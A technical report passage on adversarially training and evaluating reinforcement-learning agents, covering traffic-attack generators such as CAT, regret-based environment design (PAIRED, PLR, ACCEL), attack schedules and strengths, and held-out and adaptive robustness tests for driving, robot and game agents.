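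CAT and STRIVE are about equally effective, with attack success rates of 69% and 66% against a driver pre-trained by reinforcement learning. The same driver crashes in 14% of the unaltered scenes, so CAT's attack is not responsible for all of the 69%.

Zhang and colleagues trained driving agents from scratch on 400 scenes and tested them on 100 others, first with the recorded traffic and then with traffic that CAT generated against each trained agent. "Fixed attacks" are paths computed against the recorded drive before training.

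| Training | Crashes, recorded traffic | Crashes, attacked traffic | Route completed, recorded | Route completed, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks | 19.9% | 43.3% | 72.9% | 63.5% |
| Rule-based attacks | 15.6% | 30.3% | 62.4% | 56.7% |
| Fixed attacks | 17.2% | 37.0% | 68.9% | 63.5% |
| CAT | 13.4% | 28.2% | 72.5% | 67.6% |

Drivers trained on the rule-based attacks crashed almost as rarely as those trained with CAT, but they covered about ten percentage points less of their route in recorded traffic because they had become too cautious. CAT's advantage over fixed attacks suggests that it is worth updating the attacks as the agent improves. As in the 2018 experiment, the test attacks came from the generator used in training, so the results don't show how the driver would handle a different attacker. CAT also alters only one car per scene, so it misses pile-ups and anything a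 pedestrian or cyclist might do.

It is also unclear how many of the remaining 28% of crashes were avoidable, because CAT favors plausible paths, and a plausible path can still make a crash unavoidable. Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *From Attacks to Curricula*, address this by having a scripted expert, which is given every other car's future path, drive through each altered scene. A scene counts as solvable if the expert avoids a collision and completes at least 85% of the route. They then pair a solvable path with an unsolvable one for the same scene and adjust the forecasting model by direct preference optimization, which makes the solvable path more likely and the unsolvable one less likely.

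The number of unsolvable paths fell from 606 to 20, raising the solvable share from 96.05% to 99.87%. The attacks stayed about as dangerous, with an average minimum time to collision of 0.58 seconds both before and after. The share of unsolvable scenes in actual training could initially have been much higher than 4%. The percentages fit a total of 15,360 paths, or 32 for each of the study's 480 scenes, so there was initially more than one unsolvable path per scene on average. A generator that picks the most collision-prone of the 32 will tend to pick the unsolvable ones.

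Mei and colleagues combine the adjusted generator with a new way of choosing training scenes. They report up to 40.6% fewer training steps than a baseline method, along with fewer collisions and more of the route completed in both normal and attacked traffic. The reduction in steps is for the whole system, so it doesn't show how much the solvability check contributes on its own.

Attack success rates are a poor guide to which generator to train on, because an unavoidable crash counts as a success. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) reports that its adversary exposes more failures than earlier ones, especially in drivers that only react to the traffic around them. This helps developers find faults, but to choose training data they need to know how the retrained drivers perform. *RCG* (2025) trains drivers on scenes from several generators,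 including CAT, and measures each driver's success rate in seven test settings.

### Lowest return and highest regret

A small example shows why minimising the agent's return leads to impossible environments. Suppose a generator has to choose among three.

| Environment | Best possible return | Agent's return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hard | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| Easy | 10 | 9 | 1 |

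A generator that minimizes the agent's return picks the impossible environment. If it maximizes regret instead, it picks the hard environment, where the agent could gain 8 points, because the impossible one has a regret of 0.

An agent learns nothing from an impossible environment, and training on one can also do harm. Mei and colleagues argue that if the agent crashes whatever it does, it may learn to drive too cautiously everywhere, or training may collapse. Limits on the adversary's force and rewards for small disturbances reduce the risk, but they weaken all attacks, including those that are hard but solvable.

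Regret is also biased towards environments with short solutions. With the reward and discount of the small grid map, a six-move route is worth 0.59 and a 30-move route only $0.9^{29} \approx 0.05$. If an agent fails completely on a map of each kind, its regret equals these values, so the generator will choose the map with the six-move route. This is often welcome, because failures on simple maps are the most embarrassing and probably the easiest to correct. A developer who cares about long detours can reduce this bias by raising $\gamma$ or dividing the regret by the best possible return.

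### Estimating regret when the best return is unknown

On a small grid, a shortest-path search gives the best return exactly. In most other environments nobody knows it, and generators use substitutes.

PAIRED, which Dennis and colleagues proposed in 2020, trains a second agent for this purpose. The generator's reward is the second agent's return minus the first agent's. If the second agent scores 0, 7 and 9 in the three environments above, the estimates are 0, 5 and 0, so the generator correctly chooses the hard one. An impossible environment gives the generator no reward because both agents fail there.

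The accuracy of the estimate depends on how well the second agent performs. If that agent also scores 2 in the hard environment but 10 in the easy one, the estimates become 0, 0 and 1, and the generator chooses the easy one. This is a realistic worry because Ruderman and colleagues found that the same mazes defeated quite different agents. A second agent that learns alongside the first, on the same environments, may well have the same weaknesses. PAIRED also has to train three networks together, and changes in each one keep altering the problem for the other two.

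Prioritized level replay (PLR) generates environments at random, without a second agent. It scores each one by how much the agent could still gain there and returns to the high-scoring ones more often. One common score is the highest return the agent has achieved in that environment minus the critic's current prediction. Another is the average amount by which the agent's return exceeded the critic's prediction.

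Luck can make both scores high even when the agent has no room to improve. For example, an environment might give a return of 10 in one episode out of five and 0 in the others, whatever the agent does. The best expected return is 2, which the agent already gets, so the true regret is 0. But the highest return so far is 10, so the first score is 8, the same as in the hard environment of the table. The score can also be too low. If the agent has never succeeded, its highest return is 0 and so is the score, even if the environment is solvable. PLR is therefore likely to miss environments where the agent always fails, which are often the ones a developer most wants to find.

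*Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022) introduces ACCEL, which extends PLR by making small edits to high-scoring environments and keeping the variants that also score well. The edits are meant to turn environments that are currently too hard or too easy into ones at the edge of the agent's abilities. This partly makes up for PLR's inability to detect complete failures, since the agent can work up to a hard maze through a series of easier ones. The scores still have the same faults as in PLR.

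In the maze experiments, ACCEL produced more structured mazes than the other methods. Its successful agents roughly followed the left-hand rule, which means keeping one hand on the wall until the exit appears. This is a general method that doesn't depend on memorised routes. However, it works only if the walls are all connected, so an agent using it could still fail in a maze with a free-standing block of walls around the goal. ACCEL's training took about 350 million steps, while the results quoted for PAIRED and for a generator that minimises return came from 250 million. That makes it harder to say how much of ACCEL's advantage is due to the edits.

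Maximising regret can also fail when regret is computed exactly. For example, two rooms might look the same but have the exit behind the left door in one and the right door in the other. The best policy for each room goes straight to the correct door, but an agent that can't tell the rooms apart has to guess, so it will always have some regret. A generator that maximises regret may therefore go on producing such rooms long after the agent has learned all it can from them.

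### Regret and agents that learn the wrong goal

Choosing attacks by regret can also correct a capable agent that has learned the wrong goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) uses the example of a mouse that looks for cheese in a maze. The cheese is in the top-left corner in nearly all the training mazes, so going to the corner earns almost as much reward as going to the cheese. An agent that has learned to go to the corner navigates well, but it ends up in the wrong place when the cheese is elsewhere.

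Ordinary training may never correct this. With returns between 0 and 1 and the cheese elsewhere in 1% of the mazes, an agent that ignores the cheese loses at most 0.01 on average. If training stops once an agent is within 0.02 of the optimum, it can stop with this one. Suppose that after deployment the cheese is elsewhere in 90% of the mazes, and that heading for the corner can lower the return by more than 0.8 in each of those. The first theorem in the paper then implies that training may produce an agent that falls short of the optimum by more than 0.72. The theorem shows that this outcome is possible, but not how likely it is.

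A generator that maximises regret would concentrate on the mazes where the cheese has moved, because the agent loses the most return there. By the second theorem, an agent within $\varepsilon$ of the smallest achievable worst-case regret is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best return after deployment, however the mix of mazes changes. If the agent can see which maze it is in, some policy is optimal in every maze, so the smallest achievable worst-case regret is 0. An agent within $\varepsilon$ of that minimum has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ in each maze, and hence in any mixture of them.

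The guarantee holds only if training finds such an agent, which practical methods don't always do. In the grid-world experiments of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, agents trained on random mazes learned the wrong goal, and agents trained with regret-based methods did so less often. The more advanced methods did better, but some of their agents still went for the wrong goal. The guarantee also covers only mazes that the generator can produce, and the reward must be correct in the unusual ones.

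Minimising return does not give the same protection. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that it can leave the agent pursuing the wrong goal if even the best policy gets a low return in some environments. The generator then stays with those environments, since they keep return low without moving the cheese.

### Checking a batch of attacks

A developer should check attacks from any generator before training on them, starting with whether they are solvable. On a grid, a shortest-path search determines this in a fraction of a second. Elsewhere the developer needs a reference agent, such as a scripted expert or an agent trained in the attack environment, like the target agent that Schott and colleagues used. An environment is solvable if the reference agent completes the task. A better agent might still succeed where the reference agent fails, so discarding every environment it fails in will also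 remove some of the hardest valid attacks.

What the reference agent knows also matters. Mei and colleagues' expert knows the other cars' future paths exactly, so a scene it can only just survive may be hopeless for a driver that has to react to what it sees. *Beyond Specialization* (2026) describes a similar gap for robots that navigate by laser scanner. A planner with a map can find a way through a maze, but a network with no memory reacts only to the current scan and can't plan its way out of dead ends. Adding memory raised success rates by 3.3 percentage points on average, mostly in mazes, and directions from a planner helped more than any other change. If an agent keeps failing in environments that the planner can solve, it may need better inputs more than further attacks.

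The developer should then ask whether the change could occur under the threat model. Schott and colleagues accept disturbed states that are valid in the simulator but that its normal dynamics might never reach, such as one in which a car has suddenly jumped sideways. Pinto and colleagues suggest giving the adversary "super-powers", such as suddenly changing the friction. Attacks of this kind may be useful for training, as the results with changed mass and friction indicate, but they are misleading in a test because failing them is weak evidence that the agent is vulnerable to the threat the developer has in mind. Simple limits on speed, acceleration and overlap between objects will catch most of these attacks. Attacks that place objects, such as those on the cooking game Overcooked, need a similar rule about where an object can stand.

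The last step is to remove near-duplicates. A search by small changes produces many layouts that differ by a single wall, and a traffic generator can derive dozens of paths from one scene. If these all stay in, the agent trains mostly on a few weaknesses, and the attack success rate mostly measures those same few. Mei and colleagues limit the problem by keeping at most five altered versions of each scene. On grid maps, a developer can keep just one of several layouts that mirror one another or force the agent into the same detour.

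Removing duplicates doesn't add the kinds of attack that a generator never produces, so it makes sense to use more than one generator. *Beyond Specialization* used four map generators to train navigation agents, with a specialist for each generator and one agent trained on maps from all four. The agent trained on all four had the highest average success rate. It beat the specialists on two of the four kinds of map, including mazes, and came within 0.4 percentage points of them on the other two.

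## Retraining the agent: starting point, mixture of episodes and attack strength

Once a developer has checked a batch of attacks, they must decide whether to retrain the existing agent or start from scratch, how often to attack it, whether to update the attacks during training, and how strong to make them. Much of the evidence on these choices comes from attacks on observations or actions. The mechanisms probably also apply to environment attacks, but the exact numbers may not.

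### Fine-tuning or training from scratch

Fine-tuning means continuing to train the existing agent, now under attack. Its main advantage is that the agent can already do the task, so it earns rewards it can learn from. Ayabe, Kera and Kawamoto (2025), in *Adversarial Fine-tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control*, compared fine-tuning with training from scratch on simulated walking robots, including the one-legged Hopper and the four-legged Ant. Their attack scales each motor command by a factor that stays the same for a whole episode, as a worn motor might. They first trained a policy on recordings of an expert, then fine-tuned it for 1 million steps. A random policy scores 0 on their scale and the expert scores 100.

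| Training | Hopper, clean | Hopper, attacked | Ant, clean | Ant, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert recordings only | 111.1 | 13.7 | 119.9 | −21.0 |
| From scratch, under attack | 80.9 | 57.0 | 34.4 | 24.0 |
| Fine-tuned without attacks | 88.5 | 16.7 | 127.7 | 32.9 |
| Fine-tuned with random changes | 102.5 | 57.4 | 134.2 | 56.2 |
| Fine-tuned under attack | 84.3 | 83.5 | 130.0 | 91.6 |

The fine-tuned Ant scored 91.6 under attack, while the Ant trained from scratch scored 24.0. This gap probably overstates the advantage of fine-tuning, because the Ant trained from scratch scored only 34.4 even without attacks and so had barely learned to walk. Fine-tuning gets results sooner, but training from scratch for longer might have produced a similar score.

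The other rows help separate the effect of the attacks from that of extra training. Fine-tuning without any attacks raised the Ant's attacked score from −21.0 to 32.9. Fine-tuning with random changes to the motor commands raised it to 56.2, and with changes chosen to do harm, to 91.6. A developer who compares the retrained agent only with the original will credit the attacks with some improvement that comes from training longer.

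An agent trained from scratch has no old habits to unlearn. Fine-tuning a robot that already knows one route may only teach it to adjust that route, rather than to look for obstacles. But training from scratch takes more compute and requires the original training setup. *Risk Averse Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2019) takes a middle way, starting the perturbations only after 0.55 million steps of ordinary training.

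### When the attacked agent earns no reward

Fine-tuning can stall if the attacks disable the agent completely. Reinforcement learning strengthens actions that turn out better than expected. If every episode returns 0 and the critic has learned to expect 0, no action looks better than any other, so the agent has nothing to learn from. Chenxu Wang and Huaping Liu propose Boosted Adversarial Training (BAT) as a remedy in *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation*.

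They use Overcooked, a game in which two cooks put onions into a pot, dish out the soup and serve it. A single policy controls both cooks. The attack changes only the start of the game, by making up to three additions to the kitchen. Each puts an onion or a dish on an empty counter, or onions into an empty pot. Ordinary play could produce all of these situations, and the cooks can pick up objects from the counters, so the task should remain solvable.

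The generator has white-box access to the agent and chooses the additions in four steps:

1. Play the original kitchen and record the agent's preferred action $a_t^*$ in each state $s_t$.
2. Estimate how much each possible addition would lower the probability of those actions.
3. Discard additions that appeared often in the recorded games, since the agent is used to them.
4. Combine the additions with the highest estimates.

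The estimate in step 2 is first-order, meaning that it uses only the slope of the policy at the recorded states. If $e_0$ is the list of numbers that describes the kitchen at the start and $\hat e_0$ is the same list after the change, the estimate is

$$J(\hat e_0) = \sum_t \nabla_{e}\, \pi(a_t^* \mid s_t) \cdot (e_0 - \hat e_0)$$

Each addition affects separate inputs of the network, so the generator can score the additions one at a time and sum the results, without playing a game in an altered kitchen. This scoring assumes that the added object stays in place for the whole game and that the probabilities change in proportion to the input. It also measures how far an addition shifts the agent's behaviour, rather than how much it lowers the reward.

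The attack did far more damage than random placement, and in some kitchens it reduced the score almost to zero. Attacks computed on one agent also harmed other agents, though less severely.

The defence begins with supervised learning. Wang and Liu reason that a stray onion seldom gets in the cooks' way, so the old agent's actions would mostly still work. They record 20 games in the original kitchen and insert the extra objects into the recorded states. They then train the network to keep its action probabilities and value estimates close to the old agent's in the original states and, at the same time, to act in the altered states roughly as the old agent did without the objects.

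The second goal is loose because an agent that copied the old actions exactly might learn to ignore the objects. A temperature of 1.5 flattens the old agent's probabilities, so a 90% to 10% preference between two actions becomes about 81% to 19%. The value estimates may also differ by up to 5% without penalty. This stage only has to produce an agent that earns some reward in the altered kitchens. Reinforcement learning then continues for 8 million steps, with episodes starting from a mixture of the original kitchen, the five strongest attacks and five random placements.

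The supervised stage would not help when a wall blocks the agent's route, because the old action fails there. A developer would need demonstrations from something that can get around the wall, such as a shortest-path planner.

Wang and Liu compared BAT with giving the agent the same amount of extra training in the original kitchen, and with training agents from the same mixture of varied starts but without BAT's supervised stage. The table gives average game scores for two of the six kitchens.

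| Training | Cross: clean | Cross: random | Cross: attacked | Coordination Ring: clean | Coordination Ring: random | Coordination Ring: attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra training | 399.5 | 36.1 | 5.0 | 341.8 | 88.4 | 36.8 |
| Varied starts | 391.7 | 173.3 | 90.8 | 311.7 | 240.2 | 221.1 |
| BAT | 459.7 | 279.4 | 196.3 | 372.8 | 269.6 | 197.2 |

In Cross, BAT did best in all three conditions, though it still lost more than half its clean score under attack. Varied starts scored higher than BAT under attack in Coordination Ring (221.1 against 197.2) and Double Rings, but both leads are less than twice their standard errors and could be due to chance. BAT has a clear lead under attack in only two of the six kitchens, Cross and Clear Division. Its clean score was higher than that of extra training in all six, which suggests that retraining need not damage clean performance.

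Wang and Liu also tested RADIAL, a defence designed for small changes to an agent's observations. In Cross it scored 51.1 under attack and only 287.6 without one, so it was a poor substitute here.

Wang and Liu report no run that fine-tunes the old agent on the same mixture without the supervised stage, so it is unclear how much that stage contributes. Plain fine-tuning might not have stalled completely, since the mixture includes the original kitchen, where the agent earns plenty of reward.

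It is also unclear whether Wang and Liu recomputed the test attacks against the retrained agents. They say that the evaluation settings stayed the same throughout, which could mean that they ran the same procedure on each new agent or that they reused the same altered kitchens. They also do not say whether they excluded the five attacks used in training. The attack produces ten kitchens per agent, so if they reused them all, the agent had trained on half of its test kitchens. The score of 196.3 could then be the average of 300 in familiar kitchens and 93 in new ones. If they recomputed the attacks, the agent earned that score against an adaptive attacker, which is much better evidence of robustness. The attack still did more harm than random placement, which is weak evidence that they recomputed it.

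### What share of episodes to attack

An agent must meet an attack often enough to learn from it, but if it meets little else, it may forget how to act in the original environment. Some of the earliest evidence comes from *Whatever Does Not Kill Deep Reinforcement Learning, Makes It Stronger* (Behzadan and Munir, 2017). Behzadan and Munir took agents that had almost finished learning the video game Breakout and falsified the screen images they received. With 20% or 40% of the images attacked, the agents' scores fell and then recovered, but with 80% or 100% attacked, they did not recover during the experiment.

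They suggest that the agent can't recover until attacked examples make up a large enough part of its replay memory, the store of past steps it trains on. Even in a successful run, the score may therefore fall before it rises, so an early drop is not a reason to stop.

The best share seems to depend on the task. Ayabe and colleagues used an attack probability of 0.5 for the Hopper but 0.1 for the Ant and for HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) uses the adversary all the time on HalfCheetah, where training seldom collapses. When trained without the adversary, HalfCheetah performed well without noise but much worse under strong attacks.

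The share can also change during training. Ayabe and colleagues compared a probability $q$ that rises steadily with one that depends on the agent's progress:

$$q \leftarrow q + \eta\,(\bar R_n - \bar R_{n-1})$$

$\bar R_n$ is a smoothed average of the agent's test scores up to evaluation $n$, and $\eta$ sets how strongly $q$ reacts. Attacks become more frequent while the agent is improving and less frequent when it gets worse. Both schedules had the same average attack probability, so they differed only in timing.

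Under the rising schedule, the Hopper's clean score fell from 95.1 after 1 million steps to 76.5 after 3 million. Under the adaptive schedule, it was 100.2 and 97.5 at the same points, and the final scores under attack were similar for the two schedules (79.1 and 81.5). Ayabe and colleagues attribute the loss to the replay memory, which fills up with attacked episodes as $q$ rises, so the agent practises normal walking less and less. This is plausible, but the evidence comes mostly from the Hopper. The other two robots lost 3 points or less under the rising schedule, and the Hopper's clean score under the adaptive schedule dipped to 75.0 halfway through.

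Some agents become more robust without performing worse in clean conditions. In Ahmed's experiment with four robots on a grid, adversarial training raised the success rate under the worst attack from 2.5% to 59.2%, while the clean success rate went from 95.8% to 96.7%. The clean rates are consistent with 115 and 116 successes out of 120, so the apparent gain is one more robot reaching its goal.

A sensible default is to attack a minority of episodes at first and keep the original environment in the mixture throughout. The developer can then raise the share of attacked episodes as long as performance in the original environment does not drop.

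### Fixed attacks, alternating rounds or simultaneous training

The simplest schedule uses a fixed stock of attacks:

1. Generate attacks against the original agent.
2. Train the agent on those attacks, mixed with the original environment.
3. Stop when its results level off.

Ayabe and colleagues used a fixed stock of attacks because searching for new ones during training would have taken a lot of computation. A fixed stock also makes runs easy to repeat and compare. However, the agent can overfit, as Pinto and colleagues warned. The survey by Schott and colleagues adds that the old attacks may hardly affect the new policy, which then learns nothing from them. An attacker that is itself a trained policy also meets unfamiliar situations, because the retrained agent behaves differently from the one it was trained against. In the driving experiment with CAT, updating the attacks during training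 led to fewer crashes than using fixed ones.

Alternating schedules renew the attacks during training. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) introduced a well-studied example, ATLA (alternating training with learned adversaries), for falsified observations. As in the method of Pinto and colleagues, the agent and a learned adversary take turns training, and each stays frozen while the other trains.

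Zhang and colleagues tested ATLA on four simulated robots. Because results vary a lot between training runs, they trained 21 agents for each setting and reported the one with median robustness. The table gives returns, and "worst attack" is the lowest average return under six kinds of attack, including adversaries trained against the finished agent. The last two columns add memory of past observations and a penalty for reacting very differently to slightly different observations.

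| Robot | Ordinary: clean | Ordinary: worst attack | ATLA: clean | ATLA: worst attack | ATLA with additions: clean | ATLA with additions: worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,167 | 636 | 2,559 | 976 | 3,291 | 1,772 |
| Walker | 4,472 | 1,086 | 3,138 | 2,213 | 3,842 | 3,239 |
| Ant | 5,687 | −872 | 4,894 | 33 | 5,359 | 3,765 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,117 | −660 | 5,417 | 2,170 | 6,157 | 4,806 |

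The basic version made every robot more robust but reduced its clean return by 14% to 30%. The additions recovered much of that loss and improved robustness further. Memory without adversarial training was not enough, since an ordinary Ant with memory still scored −513 under the worst attack. The penalty is specific to observation attacks, where a small change in the input is usually meaningless. It could do harm when the change is a new obstacle, because the agent ought to react to that.

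Three of the robots trained for 5 million steps with ATLA and for 2 million without it. The extra steps probably do not explain the difference in results, because Zhang and colleagues found that longer ordinary training had no effect under strong attacks.

In simultaneous training, the attack changes along with the agent:

1. At each step, compute an attack from the agent's current policy.
2. Carry out the attacked step and record the result.
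3. Update the agent at regular intervals, so that the next attacks target the new policy.

Tan, Esfandiari and colleagues (2020), in *Robustifying Reinforcement Learning Agents via Action Space Adversarial Training*, used this loop on a simulated moon lander. A gradient calculation altered the engine commands at every step for 15,000 episodes. On their scale, a score below 1.0 generally means that the lander crashed or flew out of view. Retraining raised the average score under attack from 0.74 to 2.39 and left the clean score at 2.21. When the size of the attack was limited in a different way, the retrained agent's clean score was only 1.74. How much retraining lowers the clean score can thus depend on a seemingly minor detail of the threat model.

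The survey treats simultaneous training as alternating training with very short turns, and the ATLA experiments come close to this, with only one update per side in each turn. If the adversary changes too quickly, the agent has no stable problem to learn, but an agent that trains too long against a frozen adversary may forget how to handle earlier ones, so that both sides keep returning to old strategies. The survey notes that developers typically give the adversary more updates than the agent. Zhang and colleagues gave each side the same number and did not tune this setting.

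Alternating between attacking and retraining in short turns works for attacks that take one gradient calculation, but not for a layout search that needs thousands of episodes. With a search that slow, it makes more sense to retrain the agent for a long block, search again against the new agent, and add the new layouts to the old ones. Keeping old attacks in the training mixture helps prevent the agent from forgetting how to handle them, as does training against a population of adversaries.

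### How strong to make the attacks

A simple way to choose an attack strength is to try several and keep the one that works best, but each trial requires a full training run. A single strength may also be wrong in parts of the environment, because a push that a robot can easily absorb on open ground may knock it off a narrow bridge.

In their 2026 paper on reward-preserving attacks, Schott and colleagues let the strength depend on the situation. Let $Q_{\text{orig}}(s,a)$ be the best return still achievable in the original environment after taking action $a$ in state $s$. Let $Q_{\text{worst}}(s,a)$ be the best return achievable against the strongest permitted attacker, and $Q_{\xi}(s,a)$ the best return achievable under a particular attack $\xi$. The attack is $\alpha$-reward-preserving there if

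$$Q_{\xi}(s,a) \;\geq\; Q_{\text{worst}}(s,a) + \alpha\,\bigl(Q_{\text{orig}}(s,a) - Q_{\text{worst}}(s,a)\bigr)$$

A policy adapted to the attack must still be able to recover at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the gap in return between the worst case and the original environment. Every permitted attack qualifies when $\alpha = 0$, while $\alpha = 1$ allows only attacks that don't reduce a well-adapted agent's return.

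On the small grid map from the beginning of this report, the best return is 0.729. Suppose the attacker may place enough obstacles to block every route, so that the worst case is 0. With $\alpha = 0.6$, an attacked map must still allow a return of at least $0.6 \times 0.729 \approx 0.437$. A map whose shortest route takes eight moves passes, because it allows a return of $0.9^7 \approx 0.478$, but a map with every route blocked fails. Regret-based selection also avoids impossible maps, but it selects those where the agent falls furthest short of the best attainable return, while this rule limits how much an attack may lower that best return.

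The value of $\alpha$ also affects how cautious the agent becomes. Roughly, the best policy switches to a safer action only if this improves its worst-case return by more than $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$ times the return it loses in the original environment. That factor is 0.43 for $\alpha = 0.3$ and 1.5 for $\alpha = 0.6$. In their grid world, a version with $\alpha = 0.3$ reaches the goal, while the classical solution is too cautious to reach it.

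If the strongest permitted attacker can reduce every return to the same minimum, the right-hand side of the inequality ranks all actions exactly as the original environment does. The agent can still learn to recover from attacks, but training no longer favors safer actions.

For most agents nobody knows the best achievable returns, so Schott and colleagues train a critic that estimates the return for a given attack strength. It evaluates a reference policy, a copy of the agent that lags slightly behind it. At each step, the procedure is as follows:

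1. Estimate the reference policy's return without attacks and with attacks of full strength throughout.
2. Calculate the threshold for the chosen $\alpha$ from these two estimates.
3. Try 40 strengths, each 25% weaker than the one before, and find the strongest that keeps the estimated return above the threshold.
4. Draw the actual strength at random, so that 99% of draws fall below this limit.
5. Apply an attack of that strength, with an ordinary gradient attack supplying the direction.

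The draws in step 4 follow an exponential distribution, so most are far below the limit and their average is about a fifth of it. The occasional stronger attacks let the critic learn about the full range of strengths. The critic has to keep learning because the agent changes. If the critic's estimates become outdated, the attacks can vanish or jump to full strength.

With a reference policy, the procedure no longer guarantees a solvable environment, because it measures what a recent version of the agent can do, which may be much less than what the best policy could do. Using a recent version helps keep the difficulty suited to the agent, but the developer still needs to check separately that the attacks are solvable.

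In experiments that attacked HalfCheetah observations, Schott and colleagues fine-tuned a pre-trained agent for another 30 million steps, using three random seeds per setting. Values of $\alpha$ between 0.3 and 0.7 worked well, and 0.6 worked best. Agents trained at one constant strength were robust mainly at that strength. Drawing the strength uniformly at random gave broader robustness, but these agents scored lower than the one trained with $\alpha = 0.6$, both with and without attacks. In some further tests, agents trained for one strength were slightly better at that strength.

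These results are a good argument against training at a single strength. They are weaker evidence for the more elaborate method, because Schott and colleagues chose $\alpha$ and the maximum strengths using scores over the same range of attacks that they report. They left attacks on the dynamics to future work, so no experiment yet shows that the method helps a trained neural network cope with a slippery floor or a moved wall. For such changes, drawing strengths from a range is an easy first step, and the developer can apply the inequality to whole layouts wherever a planner can calculate the best return.

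### Signs of trouble and when to stop

The last agent in a training run is not always the most robust. Zhang and colleagues tested the full version of ATLA at five points during training, using one strong type of attack.

| Training completed | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, clean | 3,440 | 1,161 | 3,013 | 3,569 | 3,291 |
| Hopper, attacked | 716 | 631 | 1,089 | 3,181 | 2,244 |
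| Walker, attacked | 882 | 1,744 | 739 | 2,550 | 3,239 |

The Hopper was at its best after 80% of training, while the Walker became less robust midway through and then recovered. A developer should therefore save the agent at regular intervals, test each version on a separate set of attacks, and occasionally renew those attacks against the current agent. The developer can reasonably stop training once the worst result on these attacks has not improved for several tests, and keep the best version whose clean performance is above a minimum set in advance. Attacks used to decide when to stop or which version to keep no longer count as held-out.

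Flat reward on attacked episodes is usually the first sign of trouble. It helps to plot this reward separately from reward in the original environment, because improvement there can hide the problem in the overall average. If the agent never succeeds under attack, weaker attacks or a supervised stage may help it start learning. Sometimes the cause is just an unlucky random seed. In *Query-based Targeted Action-Space Adversarial Policies on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2020), adversarial training made the agent robust with only some random seeds, and the agents that had not become robust also remained vulnerable to new adversaries.

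A steady fall in clean performance suggests that the attacks are too frequent or too strong. The developer can add more original episodes to the mixture and lower $q$ until the score recovers. Some loss may be acceptable if attacks are likely and failures would be serious, but a robot that only operates on ordinary floors doesn't benefit from the added robustness.

Excessive caution is harder to notice because it can look like robustness, as when a car has few crashes because it hardly moves. Recording progress on the task alongside failures makes this visible, as it did for the drivers trained on rule-based attacks in the CAT experiment. The likely causes are attacks that no policy could survive and a permitted set much larger than the real threat.

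To detect forgetting, the developer can keep some attacks from every round and test each new agent on all of them. For example, an agent might withstand 85% of the first round's attacks after round one but only 60% after round three, when it withstands 90% of the newest ones. A developer who tested only on the newest attacks would see steady progress and miss that the agent had lost part of what it had learned. Putting some first-round attacks back into the training mixture should help, as long as the developer saves others for the next test.

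## Designing the test on attacks kept out of training

The value of a score on held-out attacks depends on how those attacks differ from the ones used in training. A good score means little if they differ only in which row of the map the wall stands in. It means much more if someone chose the wall after studying the retrained agent. The score's value also depends on which agent the attacks targeted and how many of them are independent.

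### Six levels of held-out test

The table lists six kinds of held-out test, roughly from the easiest to the hardest to pass.

| Held-out attacks | What a pass shows | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Unused attacks from the same generator, same map | The agent has not merely memorised the training attacks | Whether it has only switched to another route |
| Same generator, new maps | Its response does not depend on one layout | Weaknesses that the old agent did not have |
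| Same generator, run again on the retrained agent | This generator no longer finds much | Weaknesses that this generator cannot find |
| Adversaries from other training runs | The agent has not merely learned one adversary's habits | What an adversary trained against this agent would do |
| A different kind of generator | Robustness carries over to attacks produced in another way | Weaknesses that both generators miss |
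| An adaptive attacker with a stated budget | An attacker with this knowledge and effort finds little | What more effort or a better idea would find |

The immune precision that Chen and colleagues reported in 2018 comes from the easiest of these tests, with unused attacks on the same map.

On a new map, the agent may fail for reasons unrelated to the attack, so the developer should run it on each new map with and without the attack. If the agent reaches the goal on 70% of new maps without an attack and on 63% with one, the attack accounts for 7 percentage points of the 37% failure rate. The other 30 points come from poor generalisation to new maps, which training on more attacks may not solve.

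Attacks computed on the original agent target that agent's weaknesses, even on new maps. Running the generator again on the retrained agent corrects this. If the new attacks rarely succeed, either the agent has improved or the generator has stopped working. For example, retraining may have flattened the critic's value estimates, so that a generator that follows their gradient has little gradient to use. To help tell which explanation is right, testers can check that the generator still defeats the original agent, and that it defeats the retrained agent more often when it may place three walls instead of one.

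A trained adversary develops attack patterns that depend on its random seed, and the agent may learn to counter only those patterns. Adversaries from other training runs will often attack differently, but they were not trained against the retrained agent. Using a different kind of generator changes the attacks more, as when an agent trained on walls placed using a value map is tested on layouts from a random search. Even so, two kinds of generator can miss the same failures. For example, two traffic generators that each alter a single car will both miss pile-ups.

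The order is only approximate, since a weak generator of a new kind may be easier to withstand than a strong, familiar one run again on the new agent. Reporting results at several levels is therefore useful, because the level at which the score drops is a clue to what the agent has failed to learn.

### Adaptive tests and their budget

The definition of an adaptive test comes from research on image classifiers. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one designed after the defence is complete, using knowledge of how the defence works, and limited only by the threat model. Rerunning an old generator on the retrained agent meets only part of this definition. The generator responds to the new agent, but nobody has considered how this particular agent might fail.

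*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) warns that existing attacks and their settings have been adapted to existing defences, so they may well work badly against a new one. It considers tests with non-adaptive attacks necessary but of very limited use. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) shows how much manual work adaptive attacks take. It re-examined thirteen published defences by first reading each paper and the source code for reasons the defence might fail, then developing attacks based on what it found. For a robot on a grid, the tester might watch the retrained agent, notice that it now keeps to the top row, and put the next obstacle there.

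The attack budget has to specify what the attacker may change, what it knows about the agent, and how much it searches, measured in episodes, training steps and restarts. Developers most easily leave out search effort. Gleave and colleagues point out that training an adversary gives only a lower bound on how badly an agent can do against its worst opponent. If the attack success rate is still rising when the budget runs out, the final figure understates the agent's vulnerability, so a plot of success rate against search effort is more informative than a single number.

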